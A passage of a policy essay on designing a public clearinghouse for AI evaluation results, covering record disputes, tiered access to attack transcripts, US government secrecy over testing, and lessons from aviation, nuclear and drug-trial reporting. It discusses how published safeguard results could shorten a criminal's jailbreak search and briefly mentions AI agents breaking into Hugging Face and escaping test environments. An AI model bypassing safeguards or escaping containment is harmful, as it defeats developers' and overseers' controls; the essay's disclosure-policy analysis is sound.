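The maintainers don't choose between valid results that conflict. In their example, an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used outdated test software. The maintainers would keep the original record, mark it as disputed, link to the argument and invite the developers to submit a new result. When they wrote these rules, they had not yet faced a real dispute over contributed data. A public clearinghouse would face more disputes, since a developer could lose a government contract over a bad score. It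 should probably keep retracted scores out of its rankings and search results but leave them available to anyone who needs to check an old analysis. It could also ask evaluators to explain conflicting results. CAISI might be able to resolve the conflict between its two GLM-5.2 scores with a sentence about what changed.

Inconsistent model names can split one model's results across several entries. Batzner and colleagues' list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. If these are the same model, it should be second on the list instead of seventh and eighth. A clearinghouse should give every model version a permanent number and link each version to the one it came from. When a tester has recorded only a general name, Batzner and colleagues' software can sometimes recover the dated version from information returned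 with the model's answers.

The clearinghouse should record benchmark versions just as carefully. The International Network suggests three-part version numbers, with the last part changing for bug fixes. But repairing impossible tasks can raise a score considerably, so the clearinghouse should treat two results as directly comparable only if the full version numbers match, or if someone has shown that the fix didn't affect scores.

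The clearinghouse should label a record "superseded" only when a corrected record has replaced it. A result from a retired benchmark needs a different label, and so does a correct result for a model that its developer has replaced, because businesses may still be using that model. When the developer releases Heron 2.1, the record for Heron 2 should stay as it is, and the entry for Heron 2.1 should read "not yet tested".

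## Who should see the results, and when?

A full evaluation record for Heron 2 would include 200 transcripts, 24 of which would show the model completing a hacking task. The developer could use those 24 to improve its safeguards, but a criminal could also learn from them what to ask the model for. A clearinghouse therefore needs *tiered access*, rules that give different groups different amounts of detail from the same record.

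### What each reader would do with a result

The developer needs the most detail, because its engineers can't fix a safeguard without seeing requests that got past it. Other developers need to know about a weakness if their own models may share it, though they also have a commercial reason to quote a rival's bad score to customers. Government agencies have to decide whether to warn hospitals and power companies, and whether to buy the model themselves. A foreign institute may have to decide whether to test a model that will go on sale in both countries on the same day.

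Researchers need transcripts to find grading mistakes and undetected cheating. Most buyers need only a score, its margin of error and a plain description of what the model does badly. The rest of the public may never compare models, but they have an interest in knowing whether the government tested a product and how it responded to the result.

Here is one way to divide the information. "Release" means the model's public release.

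| Information | Tested developer | Other developers | Government agencies | Foreign institutes | Vetted researchers | Buyers and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, rules and setup of the test | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| Overall score and margin of error | At once | At release | At once | At release, close allies sooner | At release | At release |
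| General description of a weakness | At once | At once if affected | At once | At once if affected | After a fix or a deadline | After a fix or a deadline |
| Working attacks and transcripts | A sample at once | Only if affected | Specialists only | Case by case | At a secure site | No |
| Secret test items | No | No | Testers only | Auditors only | Auditors only | After retirement, except for weapons |
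| Trade secrets about the model | Already has them | No | Testers only | No | No | No |

Buyers and the public share a column because anyone can become a customer, so a warning sent to every buyer is effectively public. The developer gets only a sample of the transcripts because the transcripts usually contain secret test items. The tester should retire the items in that sample.

The column for vetted researchers depends on who does the vetting. A government could use the vetting to exclude its critics, so it should publish the criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

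### How a result can help an attacker

Suppose a criminal has accounts with five AI companies and knows 40 tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Only one of the 200 combinations of model and trick works for the attack the criminal has in mind. Trying them in random order would take about 100 attempts on average. If each attempt carries a 2% chance that the company notices and closes the account, the chance of making 100 attempts unnoticed is

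$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$$

A public table that identifies the right model cuts the search to 40 combinations, or about 20 attempts, and the criminal has a 67% chance of completing those without being noticed. A report that also describes the trick cuts the search to one attempt. Real criminals can open new accounts, so the exact numbers mean little. But ranking models by the strength of their safeguards carries some risk, and describing the trick carries much more.

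Removing the models' names would reduce the risk, and aviation's confidential reporting schemes do something similar, but a buyer can't use a score for an unnamed model.

Once the developer of a closed model has blocked a way around its safeguards, publishing the method does little harm unless it also works on other models. Developers of open-weight models can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, but secrecy is less useful for those models because attackers can remove the safeguards anyway.

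### Sharing between government institutes

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes rules for what the British and American institutes should pass on to the international network. Sharing can spare developers conflicting demands from different countries and keep institutes from duplicating each other's work. But developers may stop cooperating if an institute passes on their secrets, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. Leaked results could point attackers or rival states towards lines of research they hadn't thought promising.

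Thurnherr asks whether information that would be useful to share might contain sensitive commercial research, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

| Answers | Decision | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident |
| At least one "unclear", no "yes" | Judge case by case | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, evaluation results shared after release |
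| Yes to either | Withhold from the network for now, perhaps share with one trusted ally | Results shared before release, model weights, reports of break-ins at developers |

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful test of this scheme because it covers safeguards as well as abilities. It contained no obvious trade secrets, since anyone could download the model's weights. The security question is harder because an attacker could learn from the refusal results not to mention a criminal purpose, but an attacker with the weights hardly needs that hint. "Unclear" seems the right answer to that question, so the scheme would have officials judge the case individually. CAISI published the assessment for everyone, and I expect most officials applying the scheme would do the same, because businesses were deciding whether to adopt the model.

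If an American developer gives CAISI the same model a month before release, Thurnherr would instead have CAISI withhold the findings from the network until release, to protect the developer's trust and the American lead in AI. But other countries would face the same danger, and a warning is most useful while they still have time to prepare. Sharing the findings with one trusted ally would help only that ally.

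Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and need splitting. With narrower categories, the institute could tell every member of the network that the model's cyber safeguards are weak, and give the prompts only to institutes that will test the fix. Thurnherr also notes that developers' goodwill would matter less if institutes had the power to demand information.

### The American halt and the unpublished framework

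The executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register, requires a classified process for benchmarking cyber abilities. Agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It doesn't classify tests of biological or chemical abilities, and it doesn't direct CAISI to stop publishing.

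A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. But officials were also arguing over which part of government should do the testing, so security may not have been the only motive.

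Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) supported the National Security Agency's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI was publishing model assessments again by mid-July, but its reports on GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (the last with UK AISI) were all about Chinese models. As of early December, the centre's news list on NIST's website shows no assessment of an American model since the halt.

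However, the list also shows none for the 18 months before the halt, after the joint evaluations with UK AISI in late 2024. The halt may have stopped reports that CAISI was preparing, or it may have changed little that outsiders could see. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, goes too far in saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research. It also reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. If so, people close to the president may have more influence over what the centre publishes.

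The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the cyber benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that other companies, researchers and American allies would have to guess its contents.

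The press has reported some of the framework's contents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes reports that it covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national security risk". A person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either term. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages but had redacted nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement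 reached in September, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep parts of a testing programme secret. A developer that knows the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it. A foreign government could learn from detailed cyber results which attacks American agencies fear most. Developers might also stop handing over unreleased models if they expected every result to become public, which is a serious risk for a voluntary programme.

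These reasons apply to test items, exact thresholds and working attacks, but much less to general rules such as which kinds of model the government reviews, how long a review takes and how a company can dispute the outcome. In a letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies accept that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework, but say it must disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories come from both sides of American politics, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public won't even learn the reasoning behind an outcome.

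Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage over others. The three developers that commented on the draft could plan their launches around the rules and argue for changes that suited them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the discussions. Some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Nolan notes that others might benefit from being outside the framework because they would face fewer obstacles to a release. Without access to the rules, a company can't easily tell whether being outside the framework will help or hurt it.

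Security alone also doesn't easily explain CAISI's choice of what to publish. It has described weak safeguards in Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but has published no comparable reports on American models, even though their developers could fix the problems before publication. One innocent explanation is that American developers shared their models under agreements, while Z.ai had no such agreement. But the pattern is also consistent with a government that prefers to publicise its rivals' faults. Outsiders would have less reason to suspect this if CAISI released even short summaries of American results after each fix.

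### Do companies act on what testers find?

Secrecy would matter less if developers reliably fixed the problems that testers reported. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that they do. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. It classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

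Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

That definition is strict, so companies probably ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the tester, would count as not responding. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share without a fix would be 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. The study also relies on the researchers' judgement of which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate.

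All the findings came from published reports, so the study can't show that publication makes companies act, or whether they respond better to private warnings. It does suggest that publication alone often fails to produce a fix that outsiders can verify. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding government action in only one case.

A clearinghouse could ask the developer to respond to each serious finding and record the answer, its date and the result of any retest. Buyers could then tell whether the developer had fixed a problem, disputed it or ignored it. The Belfer Center also recommends formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, based on those in industries such as food, energy and finance.

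### Embargoes and the right of reply

An embargo delays publication until an agreed date, and outside testers already work under similar restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 could publish independent tests of the released model without approval. For tests before release, they had signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which could involve redactions. METR did publish a full report.

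Developers have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how this can conflict with evaluators' need for good access to a proprietary model. But a company that must approve a report can delay it or remove the most embarrassing part. A public body should let developers remove trade secrets and working attacks, but give them no say over the conclusions. An independent reviewer should settle disputes about what can be removed.

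A right of reply would give the developer a draft, a short period to correct mistakes and space to publish its response beside the result. This would be fair and could also make the results more accurate. Z.ai, for example, would probably have quickly noticed that CAISI had left out its prompt in GLM-5.2's mathematics tests.

The embargo has to be short because models are replaced quickly. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A further 30-day embargo would have delayed the assessment until 16 August, two days after the newer model came out. A public body could give developers a week to reply to an ordinary result, and allow longer only for details of a weakness they are fixing. Even then, it should set a final date for publishing a general description of the weakness, because otherwise developers who took longer to fix it would be protected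 for longer.

An embargo on publication shouldn't stop the tester from warning people who can reduce the danger. If a model can break into a common type of hospital software, the software's maker needs to know immediately, whether or not the AI developer has finished its reply.

### If someone breaks into the store

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A clearinghouse that held every developer's failed safeguard tests would be an especially attractive target, because a thief could look up which model is weakest against each kind of attack.

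Keeping the records in separate places doesn't automatically make them safer. Suppose any one institution has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, independently of the others. If ten institutions each keep a tenth of the records, the chance of at least one breach is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

but each breach exposes only a tenth of the material. A single store has a 2% chance of losing everything, so the expected loss is the same. Splitting the records still prevents the worst case, while a single store may be able to afford better security. The worst arrangement is for all ten institutions to keep full copies, which creates an 18% chance that somebody loses everything. Access rules should therefore limit copying as well as reading.

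A sensible compromise would be for the clearinghouse to store scores and test conditions and leave most working attacks with the institute that found them. It would still need to preserve transcripts that a government used to make a decision. It could keep those encrypted on machines with no internet connection, let approved researchers read them only on site, and log every visit. The White House framework reportedly protects submitted models in a similar way, with high-security environments and detailed access logs.

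The thief might also be an AI agent, like those that broke into Hugging Face looking for the kind of scoring information a clearinghouse would hold. Test sites should have no network connection to the clearinghouse's data store. Staff should also practise responding to a breach, because a developer told within hours which attacks have leaked may be able to block them before anyone uses them.

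## What do confidential reporting schemes in aviation and nuclear power show?

Rules about who may read a clearinghouse's records matter only if people supply the records. The American aviation and nuclear industries have for decades collected embarrassing information from pilots, airlines and power companies, mostly by promising to keep it from the public and sometimes from the regulator.

### A pilot's report to NASA

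In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and flew into a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

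The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. It expected more reports if a third party collected them and kept the reporters anonymous (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). So it pays NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

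NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's guidance describe how a report moves through the office:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved writes down what happened. A strip at the top of the form holds the writer's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. These reports keep their names.
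3. With any other report, an analyst may phone the writer to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy.
4. The analysts delete anything else that could identify a person, and combine reports of the same event.
5. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals.

If the FAA hears about the mistake from somebody else, the pilot can also use the returned strip to prove that he or she reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold. The mistake must not have been deliberate. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have reported within ten days. Except in cases of crimes and accidents, the FAA can't use the report as evidence.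 As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, with names removed, to whoever can fix it, but it can't order them to act. In 2023, after one such alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. According to its anniversary newsletter, it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though the same issue lists 8,846 for February.

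An AI clearinghouse could copy most of this procedure, but it shouldn't destroy the originals. A pilot's account is useful without the pilot's name, but anyone who doubts an evaluation result needs the transcripts to check it.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

People choose whether to report, so the reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, but the pandemic had grounded many aircraft, so the drop isn't evidence that each flight became safer. In February 2026 pilots filed 69% of the reports and mechanics filed 3%, but that doesn't mean maintenance mistakes are rare.

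Comparisons between companies can be badly misleading for the same reason. If one airline has 1,000 incidents and its staff report 40% of them, it will have 400 reports. An airline with 2,000 incidents and a reporting rate of 10% will have 200 reports, so it will look twice as safe despite having twice as many incidents. Similarly, an AI developer that submitted every failed safeguard test would look worse than one that submitted only a few of its own.

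An Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) compares people's reports of close calls there with automatic measurements of how near aeroplanes and helicopters came to each other, which gives some idea of how many events go unreported. The annual figures for the measurements are Price's monthly averages multiplied by twelve.

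| What was counted | Approximate number a year |
|---|---|
| Close calls that people reported | 18 |
| Encounters within 500 feet | 67 |
| Encounters within 1,000 feet | 790 |
| Encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 4,700 |

There was roughly one report for every four encounters under the strictest definition, and one for every 260 under the loosest. Many of the encounters that met only the looser definitions may have been routine, and some reported events may not be among those measured. Still, nobody could have worked out the number of encounters from the reports.

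Unlike the measurements, the reports described helicopters flying above the recommended altitudes, trouble with radio communications, and difficulties when one controller covered two positions. An AI clearinghouse would benefit from both kinds of information, since scores from a standard test would show how often a safeguard fails and testers' accounts would help explain why.

Even together, they did not prevent the collision. The information was spread across ten systems, and few of the people who needed it knew what was there. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, and the Army's own database contained no near misses in the area. Investigators also found that some air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, despite decades of official promises that reporting was safe. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*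 faults the FAA for failing to analyse the data sufficiently or act on it in time. A clearinghouse therefore needs staff whose job is to look for patterns and warn people about them. Otherwise, it could hold clear evidence of a danger that nobody notices.

### How airlines pool their flight data

In 2007 the FAA and the aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It combines recordings from routine flights, voluntary reports from airline staff, and public data such as accident records. The recordings resemble AI evaluations more closely than ASRS reports do, because airlines collect them whether or not anyone thinks something has gone wrong.

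MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the confidential data. Airlines remove crew and company names before sending it. Under the principles in ASIAS's *About*, each contributor still owns its data, and no other contributor can open it directly. An airline can compare itself with a combined figure for similar airlines. It might learn, for example, that 4% of its landings were too fast when the norm was 2%, but it would not learn which competitor had the best record.

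*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that participating airlines accounted for 95% of large commercial operations, but flight recordings covered only about 41%, partly because some aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60–75% of its monthly data because it had too few maintenance staff to download it. A clearinghouse for AI evaluation results could likewise have high membership and still have large gaps in the data its members send.

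ASIAS's principles forbid punitive use of the data. The FAA applied this rule so cautiously that most of its inspectors could not see even anonymous national trends. In the auditors' survey, 216 of the 292 inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS thought seeing these trends would improve their oversight of airlines. The FAA had promised to share trends with inspectors by the end of 2010, then moved the date to 2015. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still could not see the trends.

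Inspectors can act on a risk found in airlines' confidential data without knowing whose data revealed it. According to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), they check whether an airline has considered the risks that ASIAS identifies, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't. An AI clearinghouse could likewise tell regulators about a weakness that affects several models without saying whose results revealed it. It should settle what regulators will see before anyone contributes, because developers would reasonably treat wider access later as a broken promise.

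The FAA strengthened the confidentiality of such arrangements in October 2026. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes a new order that generally exempts from freedom-of-information requests any information that outsiders volunteer through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. The protection can last indefinitely, but it does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. The FAA may still publish combined figures or findings without names.

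### Has sharing made flying safer?

According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS can't have caused much of that because it only began in 2007. The FAA credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, along with new aircraft and regulations. In that team, which is older than ASIAS, government and industry study accidents and agree on remedies. The FAA lists voluntary reports as an important source for the team, so some kinds of sharing may have helped before ASIAS existed.

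Flying has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that MIT News reported. A fall of 83% in ten years is much faster than that, but some improvement would probably have happened anyway.

Fatal crashes are now so rare that a few quiet years reveal little. Take a country that expects an average of one fatal crash every five years. If crashes are independent, its chance of having none in a five-year period is

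$$e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

If a new programme halves the risk, the chance of five years without a crash rises to about 61%. Such a period would therefore be quite likely with or without the programme.

Particular remedies are easier to trace back to the data. The 2013 audit found that only 5 of the 76 safety measures identified by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team since 2007 had come from ASIAS's confidential data. By 2018 the FAA credited ASIAS data for the team's latest 22 measures. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since ASIAS also includes public data, but they suggest the programme had become more useful.

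One of those remedies concerned alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Pilots reported so many false or overcautious alarms that they risked learning to ignore them. ASIAS analysts found what was triggering the alarms, the industry made changes, and reports of false alarms fell. The changes probably made flying safer, but nobody can say how many crashes they prevented. NASA likewise says that the accidents prevented by its own scheme "are unknowable".

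### Reactor operators who grade each other

The nuclear industry had also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made a similar mistake, and the reactor's core partly melted. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, share lessons and inspect plants.

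About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, compares what they do with INPO's standards and discusses the problems with managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the rating, but the heads of the power companies learn each other's ratings at an annual meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing because the others understand exactly what it means.

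A poor INPO rating can also cost a reactor's owner money. Federal rules require owners to have insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a plant after an accident. Their main provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s many went a year without one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and electricity market reforms gave many owners stronger financial reasons to keep their plants running.

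Critics say the secrecy shields operators. Someone who lives next to a reactor can't look up its INPO rating. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC to release reports that INPO had given it in confidence. A federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in 1992, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if the government disclosed it. The court was probably right about the companies, but its ruling doesn't resolve the problem for people who live near reactors.

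Private pressure can also take a long time to work. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president later sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a largely favourable history of INPO, argues that the institute's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to intervene.

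Peer review also misses things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years without INPO's evaluators or the NRC's inspectors discovering it.

### Can a developer be anonymous?

Anonymity is harder to preserve for AI developers than for airlines. An unnamed airline could be any of more than 40, but only five American developers have testing agreements with the government. A reader who sees an unnamed model's release date, price or score on a public benchmark can probably identify it in minutes.

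Averages don't solve the problem. Imagine that a clearinghouse publishes the average rate at which five developers' models comply with harmful cyber requests. It is 12% in May and 9% in June, and only one developer has changed its model in between. Anyone can then calculate that developer's change:

$$5 \times (9 - 12) = -15 \text{ percentage points}$$

The developers can learn still more, because each knows its own score. If only two contributed, each could work out the other's score exactly.

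The clearinghouse could publish averages only when several developers have new results, and round them to make such calculations less precise. Grouping results by weakness would often be better. A finding such as "This trick worked on at least three of the 12 models we tested" would give every developer something to check without identifying the three, provided that the 12 came from enough companies. Including older and open-weight models would help to enlarge the group. Buyers and officials still need the models' names, so in their case tiered access and enforceable limits on use would have to provide the protection that anonymity provides in aviation.

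Anonymity could still protect individuals. ASRS hides a pilot's identity, and the leading AI developers and testing organisations employ thousands of people. A similar channel could take reports from staff who saw a company stop a test early, relabel a bad run or leave a result out of a report. But if only six people worked on the test, their employer might guess who reported it. To reduce this risk, the channel could wait for similar reports from several companies before publishing, and remove details of the test before passing on urgent warnings. As with ASRS, the people who receive the reports should not work for the companies or have the power to punish them.

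### Rivals without a shared fate

Reactor operators have a strong reason to care about each other's plants, because an accident at one can lead governments to close others. Germany closed eight of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. American power companies were also mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company that let another company's engineers visit its plant was unlikely to lose customers as a result.

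Frontier developers compete for the same customers and release new models every few months. A serious accident could bring new restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure at one company might send business to the others. An engineer who spent two weeks inspecting a rival's laboratory would also learn a great deal that could help their own company build its next model. AI peer reviews modeled on INPO's would therefore need independent evaluators, or former employees who had agreed not to join a competitor for some time.

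Airlines share information even though they compete, but it is mostly about hazards, such as false alarms, and gives competitors little commercial advantage. AI developers could start with the nearest equivalents: flaws in common test software, techniques that bypass safeguards on several models, and incidents in which an agent escaped its test environment. Scores for unreleased models reveal what a company is about to sell, so rivals should get those only at release.

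Developers may not share even the easier material out of goodwill alone. Insurers could offer them better terms for taking part, as the nuclear insurer does, and large customers could ask for proof of participation before signing a contract. This would help only if insurers and customers also checked what each developer had contributed, because a company could otherwise join, send nothing and still get the benefits of membership.

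Speed is another difficulty. INPO's two-year cycle suits a reactor that runs for decades, but a frontier model may have several successors within two years. ASRS's five-day screening is a better precedent for AI. A clearinghouse could send out a short warning first and finish the full evaluation later.

Permanent confidentiality is also a danger. According to a National Academies presentation on the aviation programmes, their restricted membership limits how much they can learn from outsiders, and they may be poorly suited to finding hazards nobody knows about yet. Such hazards are a large part of the worry about frontier AI. A clearinghouse could rotate outside experts through its analysis team and give vetted researchers access to records after a fixed period.

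Aviation and nuclear power have strong public regulators as well as confidential schemes. The FAA can punish an airline for violations the FAA discovers on its own. The NTSB publishes its crash investigations, and the NRC publishes most of its inspection reports and can shut a reactor. People who distrust INPO's private ratings can at least read the NRC's findings. The American government's tests of frontier models are voluntary and mostly unpublished, so a fully confidential clearinghouse would leave the public with much less information than INPO's critics have. An AI clearinghouse should publish at least basic results for every released model by name. If a developer ignores a serious private warning, the clearinghouse should have to tell an authority that can act by a set deadline.

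## What do public registries of drug trials and software flaws show?

Drug companies have to list most clinical trials in a public registry before they know the results, and post the results afterwards. Security researchers and software companies list each newly disclosed software flaw in a public registry under its own number. Anyone can read these registries, so outsiders can measure how complete they are, which is much harder with the confidential schemes in aviation and nuclear power.

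### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

*Selective reporting* means publishing some results and holding back others because of what they show. It is hard to measure because outsiders rarely have the missing results. For drugs, though, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a second set of records, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to send the agency its trial results, including those it never publishes.

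For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files and looked for each one in medical journals.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

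Doctors who relied on journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be successes. In 11 cases, the journal article highlighted a favourable measure instead of the one the researchers had planned to use. The drugs' average benefit was 32% larger in the published figures than in the FDA's. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

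The FDA had a fuller record of drug trials than the journals did. Anyone willing to search could find many of its reviews, but doctors mostly read journals. CAISI's unpublished evaluations are even less useful to a hospital choosing an AI model, because the hospital cannot read them.

### Registering a trial in advance

The main remedy is to make researchers announce a trial before they know how it will turn out. The US National Library of Medicine opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. The sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for the trial) enters the treatment, the planned number of patients, the main outcome and when researchers will measure it. The sponsor can revise the entry, but the website keeps the earlier versions. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials unless they were registered before the first patient joined. A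 2007 law required sponsors of most later-stage trials of FDA-regulated products to post results on the site, normally within a year of finishing.

Readers of a registry can see when a trial ended long ago but its entry still has no results. They can also see when a sponsor has changed the outcome it reports. For example, a company might register a heart drug trial to count deaths, find no difference, and then publish an article reporting that the drug lowered cholesterol.

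Some evidence suggests that registration works. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to register that outcome, only 2 of 25 did. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but registration may not explain all of it, because ordinary treatment had improved, which made it harder for new drugs to show a benefit. Turner and colleagues also repeated their comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. Companies had openly published 7 of 15 unsuccessful trials, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study.

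Registering a trial doesn't help much if nobody compares its registry entry with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues made this comparison in *COMPare* (2019) for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They judged that 58 had misreported their outcomes badly enough to need a correction letter. The journals published only 23 of those letters.

### How many sponsors report

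Early compliance with the 2007 law was poor. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) found that sponsors had reported results for 13% of 13,327 trials within a year and for 38% at any time. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) studied 4,209 trials whose results came due after tighter rules took effect in 2018. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of those trials on time and for 64% at any time.

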